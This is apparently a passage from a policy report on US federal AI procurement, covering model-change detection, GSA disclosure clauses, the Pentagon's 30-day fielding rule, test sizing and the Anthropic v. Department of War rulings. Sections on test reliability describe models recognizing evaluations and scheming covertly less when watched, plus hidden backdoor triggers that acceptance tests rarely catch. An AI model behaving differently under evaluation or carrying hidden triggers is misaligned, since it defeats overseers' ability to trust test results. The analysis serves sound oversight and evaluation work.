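The test is also poor at finding faults that affect only some requests. It measures a squared distance, so a fault in 16 percent of requests produces only 2.6 percent of the distance it would produce if it affected every request. At 0.8 percent of requests, the figure is less than 0.01 percent. A customer who ran this test on Claude in August 2025 would probably have missed the misdirected requests for weeks.

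Newer methods need fewer answers from the service. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that compares one answer to each prompt with about 100 from a trusted copy of the model on the tester's own computer. The test ranks the service's answer among these by how probable it is under the trusted copy. Over many prompts, every rank should be equally common if the models are the same, so if the service's answers keep ranking near one end, it is running something else. *DiFR* also considers checks in which the tester and the service share a random seed, which makes their answers more directly comparable. All of these methods need a trusted copy of the weights, so a customer cannot use them without the supplier's help to check a model that the supplier keeps secret.

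*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticizes earlier studies of changing models because none states the smallest change it could reliably detect. Certifiers would need that figure because a finding of no change might mean only that the test was too small to detect one.

### What US contracts require suppliers to disclose

Customers would have less to investigate if suppliers announced their changes. In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22 sets general policy for buying AI. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) quotes the memorandum as requiring agencies to "communicate clear and specific requirements" that make it easy for vendors to offer advanced AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government,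 has written duties about model changes into contract clause 552.239-7001.

GSA issued a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a heavily revised one in June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the revisions.

| Event | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier plans to withdraw or replace a model | Reasonable effort to offer the new model alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | 30 days' notice, with access to both models for a minimum period |
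| Supplier plans another important change to a model | No general duty to give notice in advance | 30 days' notice |
| Supplier finds that a change has made answers more biased, less truthful or less safe | Notice within 7 days | Notice within 7 days |
| Supplier makes an emergency or unplanned change | No separate rule | Immediate notice, followed by the options for repairing or reversing it |

The June draft also requires a notice to include a description of the change, its known drawbacks and how the supplier evaluated it. But the supplier need not reveal its weights, source code or trade secrets.

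Both drafts let the government run its own tests at any time without showing them to the supplier, because a supplier that knew the questions could train a model to answer them well. The March draft adds that the tests may cover the system as government users receive it, including its settings. But it also lets the parties to an individual order revise the whole section on model changes, so an agency in a hurry could agree to drop the notice periods.

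Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft passes duties down to four kinds of company. The developer trains the model, the operator runs it on servers, the integrator writes the system prompt and connects the documents, and the service provider delivers the finished product. These roles correspond well to the layers that changed in the four incidents. A developer would be responsible for the GPT-4 and GPT-4o updates, an operator for Claude's faults, and probably an integrator for Grok's old instructions.

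Many contractors build on models they did not develop. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that these contractors cannot force the developers to cooperate or share information, and it asked GSA not to hold a contractor liable when a model's supplier refuses. The objection is reasonable, since a small integrator has little influence over OpenAI or Google. But if GSA had granted the request in full, there might have been nobody responsible for telling the government about a change to the weights.

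In September 2026, GSA adopted the clause for new contracts as a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from the normal regulations before it completes formal rulemaking. GSA had incorporated some of the public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and the starting date was October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes the clause as combining notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. Zava recommends that private companies copy this arrangement, because a customer who is only warned that a model is about to disappear still doesn't know whether its replacement works.

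The June draft's terms would have helped most with GPT-4 in 2023. An agency would have had at least 30 days' warning and a chance to run its software on the new version, which would have exposed the extra punctuation immediately. The terms would have helped less with GPT-4o. OpenAI expected that update to have a subtle effect, so it might not have considered it important enough to report in advance, and the agency might have heard about the emergency change to the system prompt first. OpenAI recognized the fault on April 27, and a notice sent seven days later would have arrived after the old version was back.

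With Claude, the seven days would not have started until Anthropic identified a fault, well after users began complaining. The June draft could even make such a fault harder to find, because it bars the supplier's staff from reading government prompts and answers. That protects sensitive information but leaves government users to notice when the answers get worse.

The clause also does not automatically cover the Pentagon's main AI contracts. CDAO made the four July 2025 awards under its own purchasing authority, and GSA's deviation applies to new contracts. The Pentagon could write similar terms into its own agreements, or get GSA's terms when it buys through GSA.

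## The Pentagon's rule that new models be fielded within 30 days

GSA's draft clause would give agencies 30 days' notice before a supplier changes a model. The Pentagon's own 30-day rule is meant to make models change faster. Since January 2026, the department has wanted the latest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. A month is long enough to run millions of automated tests on a new version, but far too short for people to grade that many answers. The department has published little about testing the answers.

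### What the January 2026 memorandum orders

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the rule in a January 9 memorandum to senior leaders and commanders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He directed CDAO to arrange a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

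CDAO has to make deployment within 30 days possible, which is not quite an order to install every new model everywhere. Hegseth did not define "latest" or say whether a trial version counts as deployed. The 30 days start at public release, so a supplier could let the department test a model weeks earlier without breaking the rule. Still, the criterion gives suppliers a strong reason to replace models quickly, and a company would gain nothing under the criterion by offering to keep a tested version running for five years.

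In the best-known sentence, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what the people responsible for it intend. He gave no estimate of either risk and did not separate clerical work from combat, though the strategy covers both. GenAI.mil is one of its seven priority projects, and another, Agent Network, will develop agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". His comparison is plausible for a model that fills in travel forms but much harder to accept for one that ranks targets, because a single wrong answer there can kill people.

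The Department of War memorandum treats testing mainly as an obstacle. Its list of "blockers" to eliminate includes "test and evaluation and certification", along with contracting, hiring and limits on data sharing. The memorandum also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board, under the under secretary for research and engineering, that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive the operational testing that federal law requires for major weapons programs. But Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board might be able to waive its testing rules, even though the directive does not let the deputy secretary waive them.

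Leaders receive monthly reports on how fast the priority projects deploy AI. Later funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Frequent errors would presumably lower a system's measured effect on missions only if somebody counted them.

### The case for speed

The department has good reasons to want new models sooner. A system needs a security approval, called an authorization to operate, before it can run on a military network. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in July 2026 that getting one can take up to two years, so a model may be outdated before anyone uses it, according to ExecutiveGov. With a two-year delay, the models that researchers tested in the Taiwan wargame in 2024 would only now be reaching military users.

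Waiting also leads to more errors. Suppose an old model gets 3 percent of requests wrong and its successor gets 1 percent wrong. If half a million people each send one request a day, each day of delay results in 10,000 more wrong answers than the new model would have given. People can die when a correction is ready but delivered late, as they did at Dhahran.

Users report large gains. According to Military Times (2026), the department told Congress in May that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. The same job traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. One official told Vincent that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official attributed the difference to the government systems' lack of agents and an inbox connection,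 which a newer model would not fix.

Emil Michael, the under secretary, told reporters that relying on one company's model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because that company might have fallen behind. He said the lead changes every month, "maybe every week". Having several suppliers protects the department if one falls behind, but it also increases the number of versions to test.

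This is a strong case against two-year approvals but a weaker one against testing the models' answers, because according to public accounts, the delays came from building and securing the systems around the models.

### How long the models have taken

The clearest example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which military users got in April 2026, eight weeks after commercial customers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) lists a second arrival that month, Gemini 3.0 Flash, which Google had released to the public in December. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the version number of that company's model.

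| Model | Network | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GenAI.mil | 8 weeks after commercial release, with some weeks of preview use before that |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | GenAI.mil | About 4 months after public release |
| GPT-5.4 Terra | GenAI.mil | August 31, when GPT-5.6 Terra was already OpenAI's latest |
| Grok for Government | GenAI.mil | August 31, version not announced |
| ChatGPT and Grok in Maven | Classified | In use by early September, versions not announced |

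Gemini 3.1 Pro took nearly twice as long as the rule allows, unless the preview counts. ChatGPT was out of date on its first day, but that was a first installation. Tucker reports that work on it began in February and that OpenAI had expected to finish in early July. Updating a system already running should be quicker, so the arrival of GPT-5.6 will be a fairer test of the rule.

Grok's date is less certain than it appears in the table. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in February that the portal had added Grok three days before Christmas. Tucker reports that officials signed an agreement around that time but did not announce a deployment until the end of August, which would explain the difference.

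Outsiders cannot measure the delay in fielding new models on classified networks. In May, the department announced deals to put more companies' models on these networks, but Obis (2026), in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, wrote that it was unclear when the models would be available. Michael referred in September to "newer versions" of ChatGPT in Maven, but these may still have been months behind the public version.

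The published accounts of testing are about security. A former defense official who took part in such tests told Tucker the process was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the computing environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Google's head of government sales told Nextgov that the company separates government users by software instead of giving them their own data centers, which speeds up approval. OpenAI says its models on GenAI.mil have safeguards to promote "robustness and reliability". None of these accounts gives an error rate for any version or a measure of how much its answers vary with chance or wording.

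Suppliers have not slowed their releases to let the department catch up. At the end of August, OpenAI's latest frontier model was GPT-5.6 Terra. By late November, the company's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on the exam of easy questions that Google's researchers built. If a supplier releases a model every two weeks and each one takes the full 30 days to reach the troops, two newer versions will be out by the time it arrives. With three suppliers on that schedule, testers would have six or seven versions to test at any time. They could skip some, but the rule favors the latest model over the best-tested one.

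### Six million runs

How much testing would a new version need? Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of requests and that the runs are independent, so that one result does not affect the next. The chance of n runs without a failure is:

(1 − p)^n

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. Solving for p gives approximately:

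p = 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. This is why 300 clean runs support an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs (exactly 2,995).

That number can stay at 3,000 or grow to 6 million, depending on what the certifier wants to claim.

| Claim: the model fails less than once in 1,000 | Clean runs needed |
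|---|---|
| On average, across everything users ask | 3,000 |
| In each of 200 scenarios, averaged over users' phrasings | 600,000 |
| In each of 200 scenarios, for each of 10 wordings | 6,000,000 |

The first row pools all the runs, which is legitimate if the claim is about an average and the test requests are a random sample of what users will send, even if some scenarios are harder than others. But an average can hide a dangerous exception. Suppose the 200 scenarios are equally common, and the model fails 10 percent of the time in the one where a hospital stands beside the target and never in the others. Its average failure rate is 1 in 2,000, so the claim in the first row is true. If 3,000 runs are spread evenly, the hospital scenario gets only 15, and the model has about a one in five chance of passing all of them.

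Testers should pool runs from different scenarios to make a claim about each one only if they have good reason to think the scenarios have the same failure rate. That assumption may be reasonable for simple copying tasks, but for a language model giving advice, the tests need to establish it.

The bottom row's 30,000 runs per scenario test ten wordings thoroughly, but as evidence about how the model handles other phrasings, they amount to a sample of ten. Even if the model handles all ten perfectly, the tester can rule out only that it fails on more than about 26 percent of phrasings. The middle row runs 3,000 different phrasings of each scenario once each, which gives better evidence about other phrasings with a tenth as many runs. It requires a fair sample of phrasings, and the closest approximation is a log of what real users have typed.

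A model ten times better than the standard would still fail many of the 2,000 tests if each required a perfect record. If it fails an average of once in 10,000 runs on every wording, it has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 runs, so it would fail about 520 tests. A model that fails an average of once in 1,000 runs would pass about 100 by luck. Testers can allow for failures by doing more runs. Establishing the bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,750 runs with one failure and about 6,300 with two. Testers should decide how many failures to allow before they start, because a tester who keeps going until the results look good has not established the bound.

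The bound applies only to the version that produced the runs. A new version has its own failure rate, and there are no runs of it yet. Runs of the old version would count as evidence about a closely related new one if there were a known limit on how much an update can change the failure rate. If updates never more than doubled it, a bound of 1 in 1,000 on the old version would imply 1 in 500 on the new one. GPT-4's history does not support assuming such a limit, since its error rate on prime numbers tripled between two versions three months apart.

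The old grades still apply if engineers change only the serving software and a deterministic server returns the same text as before for each test prompt.

### Who would do the testing

Running 6 million requests in 30 days is relatively easy. It requires an average of 2.3 requests a second. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long and the supplier charges $10 per million tokens, the bill is about $60,000.

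Grading 6 million answers at one minute each would take 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work for one person. Finishing within the 30 days would take about 600 people.

Congress created the Pentagon's central testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to give it an independent view of whether weapons work. The office approves test plans and reviews the results, while the armed services' own test agencies run most of the trials. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to about 45 and ended its contractor support, arguing that much of its work was redundant. The services' test agencies remained, but the cut roughly halved the staff who can tell a service that its test was inadequate, just before the number of AI models began to grow.

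In December 2024 the office had issued DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The policy behind the manual calls for evaluation to continue after a system enters service, which is the right approach for a component that keeps changing. But the office concentrates on programs under its formal oversight, and a chat portal running commercial models may never be one of them. Maven is more likely to be, since the department's leaders have ordered that it become a formal program.

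Congress set a broader requirement in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which mandates a team to assess the department's AI models and, by June 2027, a department-wide framework for assessing them. That deadline is 17 months after Hegseth's memorandum, so even if only one new model arrived every 30 days, about 17 would arrive before the framework was due. The House committee's version of the 2027 bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which would require more testing without adding testers.

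In November 2026 the department renamed CDAO, the office that has to carry out the 30-day rule, as the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now names only two officials and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven program. An anonymous source said that several senior posts were empty. Existing programs may continue "uninterrupted", as Stanley has said, but a commander who wants to know who approved the model now running in Maven has no publicly named head of the program to ask.

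The most detailed proposal for building up capacity is the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. The proposal builds on a pilot project that the department began with the company Scale AI in February 2024, and would have CDAO do the following:

- keep a central collection of military benchmarks and past results, so that testers can compare versions over time
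- test models before awarding a contract, and use the scores in the decision
- have its own specialists attack each model before deployment, a practice called red-teaming
- test again after deployment, to catch performance that has got worse
- measure how well people and models work together, as well as the models alone

The central collection would give customers the record of past behavior they need to detect a silent change. The proposal notes that there is no consensus on how often to retest and calls for the department to study the question. When a model's weights can change every month, it makes sense to retest after each announced change and run routine checks in between for unannounced ones.

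The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. If three suppliers each delivered a model a month, running 6 million requests on each of the 36 versions would cost about $2.2 million a year at the price assumed above. Paying people $150,000 a year each to grade the answers would cost $7.5 million per version, so the new money would cover grading for only one. The Federation also proposes giving the red-teaming to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell because of its technical skill. According to a launch statement from the Department of War, that cell drove the creation of GenAI.mil. The cell would therefore be attacking models that its own project needs, which is an argument for giving the job to another group.

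### Can automated tests keep pace?

A program can start testing a new model within minutes of its release, run without breaks, and repeat the tests at little cost. It can also grade tasks that have a definite answer, such as by checking a grid reference character by character or confirming that a building on the no-strike list stayed off the target list. For these tasks, 6 million runs in a month is a modest workload, so a 30-day rule can be met without skipping the tests.

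Free-text advice is harder to grade, because the grader usually has to be another language model, which also makes mistakes. If it misses half the failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs support a bound of only 1 in 500 on the failure rate. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of good answers, 6 million runs produce about 60,000 false alarms, which six people could recheck in a month, working 1,000 hours in total. Automated grading therefore makes the labor manageable, provided that somebody measures the grader's errors against human judgment before it is used and again whenever it is replaced.

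Automated tests can find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o ran on time and gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. Automated tests also can't show how operators will respond to a new model. The Federation of American Scientists describes an American project on autonomous air combat in which test pilots often took back control too early because they distrusted the software's unfamiliar tactics. Finding this out required pilots, and repeating the work for each new version would take them away from other duties every month.

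Some models can also detect when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing.

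Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined covert rule-breaking, such as hiding relevant information from the user. This behavior became rarer when a model's written reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more common when the reasoning treated it as real.

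This undermines the 3/n calculation, which assumes that test runs and real requests come from the same source. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100 real requests but never when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 90 percent of tests. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. More runs will only make them more confident in the wrong figure. The effect is probably small for summaries and travel forms, where a model has little reason to act differently. It could be larger for a staged crisis or a made-up target list.

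The best remedy is to make the tests indistinguishable from use. Testers can replay logged requests from users, or send each live request to both the old and new models and show the user only the old model's answer. On a portal as busy as GenAI.mil, this would yield 3,000 realistic runs within minutes, though grading them would still take time. If a supplier handed over a model before its public release, testers could have more than 30 days without delaying anyone.

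Replay works less well for agents, because testers cannot let a trial version send the email or change the database. They have to build imitations of these systems, which the model may recognize as fake. Rare situations are also a problem. Real users may supply only a handful of requests a year about a hospital beside a target, while a certifier wants 3,000. Testers have to invent the rest, so a model is most likely to recognize the test in the most dangerous scenarios.

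## Anthropic v. Department of War: who can change a deployed model

A department that replaces its models every month depends on whoever trains the next one. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in two federal courts over how much power this dependence gives a supplier. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter, monitor or switch off Claude once it was running on the department's own systems. It left open whether the department could trust the next version, a question the two courts weighed very differently.

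### A contract dispute and a four-page memorandum

In fall 2025 the department planned to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum required an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts, and he gave the company until February 27 to agree. It refused, and on March 3 he designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that the company challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

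The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the department's reasons at length. They come from a March 2 memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt the military had crossed its red lines. He wrote that Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He also argued that AI is so opaque that a supplier could slip an unapproved change into a new model, leaving the department with hidden biases or backdoors.

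Michael's suspicion rested on Anthropic's restrictions, its statements to the press, and a question one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) mentions media reports that the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Anthropic told the department that it did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

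### From delivery to operational use

Anthropic's answer to the memorandum came mainly from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, in a sworn declaration. The California order summarizes how, on this account, a new version of Claude reached military users:

1. Anthropic trains a complete new model. It cannot patch the installed one as a programmer would patch ordinary software.
2. It hands the model to the department or to one of the department's main contractors.
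3. The cloud companies that host the model and the department test its security and run their own evaluations. They send it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behavior with model baselines and with human responses.
4. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback and requests, but does not run or supervise the evaluation.
5. Once the new model has passed and the department has approved it, it replaces the old one entirely.

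The department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Once a model is deployed, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. Claude Gov's monitor records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block an answer. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the bans at the center of the dispute.

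The evidence that Anthropic had no access is strong. Ramasamy's word alone would be weak evidence, because he works for the company that brought the case, but the government offered no evidence against it and relied on his description of the testing in its own legal argument. The department runs the networks and was well placed to find a hidden connection to Anthropic. It told the court that it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for intrusions, and never claimed to have found one.

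The evidence about the quality of the tests is weaker. It comes from an employee of the supplier describing tests that other people carry out, and the order gives no number of prompts, pass mark or error rate. The order does at least indicate that somebody checks the answers of models bound for these systems, which the department's public statements about GenAI.mil do not.

Ramasamy's account also rules out "drift" in Michael's sense, because a deployed model's weights are fixed and use does not change them. The answers can still get worse if someone changes the system prompt, the retrieved documents or the serving software. On a classified network, the people best placed to make a silent change to Claude worked for the department, its contractors and its cloud providers. The order describes an approval path for new models but does not mention one for changes to the prompts, documents and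 software around them.

### How the government's argument changed

The government first argued that Anthropic might interfere with a running model, and by the end it was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a bad new one.

| When | What the government said it feared |
|---|---|
| March 2, Michael's memorandum | Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during operations; Claude could drift; a new model could contain hidden changes |
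| March 17, Michael's first declaration | Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off "before or during a military operation" |
| March 24, Michael's second declaration | Risks from updates to the model |
| Later briefs in California | Anthropic could deliver a "poisoned" new version; real-time access was not the department's "true concern" |

Judges in the Washington case reasoned similarly at a hearing on May 19. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" because the department would still have an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

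The later argument is much better than the earlier one. Whoever trains a model has enormous influence over what it will and won't do, and a customer who receives only the finished weights cannot identify that influence by inspecting them. But the argument applies to every supplier. The ChatGPT and Grok models that replaced Claude in Maven can also fairly be described as unpredictable black boxes. In California, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other such model.

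The remaining issue was trust. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". In its California briefs, the government said that whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". If the government feared this, signing the contract would not have removed the fear, as the California court pointed out in its order.

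The government's conduct suggests that officials were not equally worried about every Anthropic model. The department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, which would have been reckless if Anthropic could have sabotaged it at any moment, but makes sense if the installed version could not change. Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, in April, and the order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying it. Those reports are harder to reconcile with a fear of future versions. An official could reasonably trust a supplier's model to look for software flaws and not to help plan strikes, but the memorandum did not draw that distinction.

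### What acceptance testing can and cannot find

A customer runs acceptance tests on a new version before using it. If Anthropic, or any other supplier, had tampered with a version in training, the chance that these tests would detect it would depend mostly on how narrow the change was.

| What the supplier did to the new version | Would acceptance tests find it? |
|---|---|
| Trained it to refuse a whole class of requests | Almost certainly, if testers send such requests |
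| Made it worse at one task | Only if testers measure that task in both versions |
| Tilted its advice slightly in one direction | Only with many runs and an agreed standard for good advice |
| Trained it to misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the prompt | Rarely |

New refusals are the easiest change to catch. Suppose a new version refuses 5 percent of requests about planning strikes, and the old one refused none. The chance that the new version answers all of 59 such requests is 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent, so testers could probably detect the change in an afternoon. Anthropic had said openly which uses it opposed, which also made new refusals the most likely change.

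A loss of skill takes longer to detect. Testers first have to think of testing the affected task. If its error rate rises from 10 to 15 percent, they then need about 690 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Suppliers sometimes weaken a model's skills on purpose. In November 2026 a software developer complained that Claude sabotaged machine learning research. According to *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade such answers "at serving time", but that it had limited some AI research skills when training its Fable 5.2 model. The spokesperson gave the example of kernel work, which means writing the small programs that run directly on a GPU. A customer could have measured the loss by comparing Fable 5.2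 with its predecessor on kernel work, but would have missed it by testing only translation and summaries.

A trigger is far harder to find. Suppose a version gives wrong coordinates only when a prompt names one specific town and one specific military unit. With 200,000 possible towns and 10,000 possible units, there are 2 billion combinations, so 6 million test prompts that each name a random town and unit would have only about a 0.3 percent chance of including the right pair. The version would answer all other prompts correctly, so a good score would not show whether the trigger existed.

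A saboteur's trigger does damage only if it comes up in real use, so testers may be able to catch it by replaying logged requests. If it appears in one real request in 1,000, replaying 3,000 gives them about a 95 percent chance of including it at least once, although someone must still notice that the answer is wrong. A trigger tied to a war that has not started would not be in any log. Testers can look for one using invented scenarios and future dates, but they cannot try every possibility.

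Neither of two checks described earlier can show whether a new version was tampered with before delivery. A matching hash proves only that the installed file is the one the department tested, which rules out a swap after approval. The statistical test for detecting a changed model would flag every new version, tampered with or not, because each produces different text from the one before.

The government never argued this in detail. The California order notes that the government gave no evidence that its existing tests would miss a flaw planted by Anthropic. Explaining what such tests miss would have helped the government's case, but also raised doubts about every other supplier's models.

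The government also had no evidence that Anthropic intended to plant anything in its models. Accidents are better documented. For example, OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, although nobody had tried to hide it. Dropping a supplier that the department distrusts may reduce the risk of sabotage, but any replacement could also make an honest mistake.

### Two laws, two rulings

The two courts reached opposite results partly because the laws define a supply chain risk differently.

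| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Whose actions count | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | The same kinds of act, and also "manipulate" a product |
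| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Lin ruled that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. In Lin's view, the memorandum rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology that Anthropic could easily have cleared up. Lin also held that the law targets covert acts and that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage.

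Lin reasoned that future versions created no emergency that justified acting without notice, because the department decides when to install a new model and tests it first. She also reasoned that many suppliers of defense software could try to hide something in an update, so that possibility alone could not make Anthropic an adversary. The ruling left the department free to choose a different supplier.

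Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected that Lin's decision gives too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Planners do need to know in advance what a system will do. But a written ban creates fairly little uncertainty, because planners can read it and Anthropic could not enforce it on a deployed model.

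Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government under the 2018 law. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny, which quotes the opinion, reports that the two judges found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk. Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

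The majority assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" a change to Claude's design that would stop the model from performing functions the department considered authorized and necessary.

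Anthropic's brief argued that Hegseth should have considered narrower steps, including operational controls. The majority accepted that he could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. It also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and she read it to mean only acts that are deliberately subversive and deceptive. On that reading, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

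The majority's approach makes sense for an officer whose model refuses a request in the middle of an operation, because the refusal does the same damage whatever the motive. Henderson's distinction is more useful to testers. They can check a restriction that the supplier discloses, and planners can work around it, but they may never find one that the supplier has hidden.

The amber remark is right up to a point, because a department that wants each new model within 30 days of release will regularly be installing models whose training it did not control. But the department could still reject any particular version that looked suspicious and keep the approved one in service while it looked for a replacement. How safe that would be depends on how well its tests detect bad versions, and neither side gave the courts figures on that.

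The ruling may also affect what suppliers are willing to disclose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Michael that the proposed restrictions came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Certifiers want that kind of information. The majority stressed that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety, so a supplier should still be able to warn of a weakness without forbidding the use. Some suppliers may nevertheless decide that it is safer to disclose less. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, called the result "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and argued that it increases uncertainty for contractors.

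On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. This argument concerns the reach of the law and would not settle how to test a new model version. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing when it was last updated in mid-November.

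### When the supplier runs the servers

Ramasamy's evidence concerns models that Anthropic has handed over for use on the department's systems. It does not apply to a model that customers reach through the supplier's cloud service, even if the model has the same name.

| | Claude Gov on the department's systems | Commercial Claude on Anthropic's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when a new version replaces the old one? | The department, after tests | Anthropic |
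| Can safeguards step in while the model is working? | No, they only record risk scores | Yes, in some cases |
| Can Anthropic switch the model off? | No | Yes |

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial Claude model instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. The government cited the episode against Anthropic, but the California order found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even negligent. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to get the model working for the agency. It could do this because it had access to the model, and that access would also have let it change the model in ways the agency did not want.

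A hosted model can also disappear without warning. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026). So the kind of switch Michael feared exists for commercial customers, although in this case it was used at the government's insistence.

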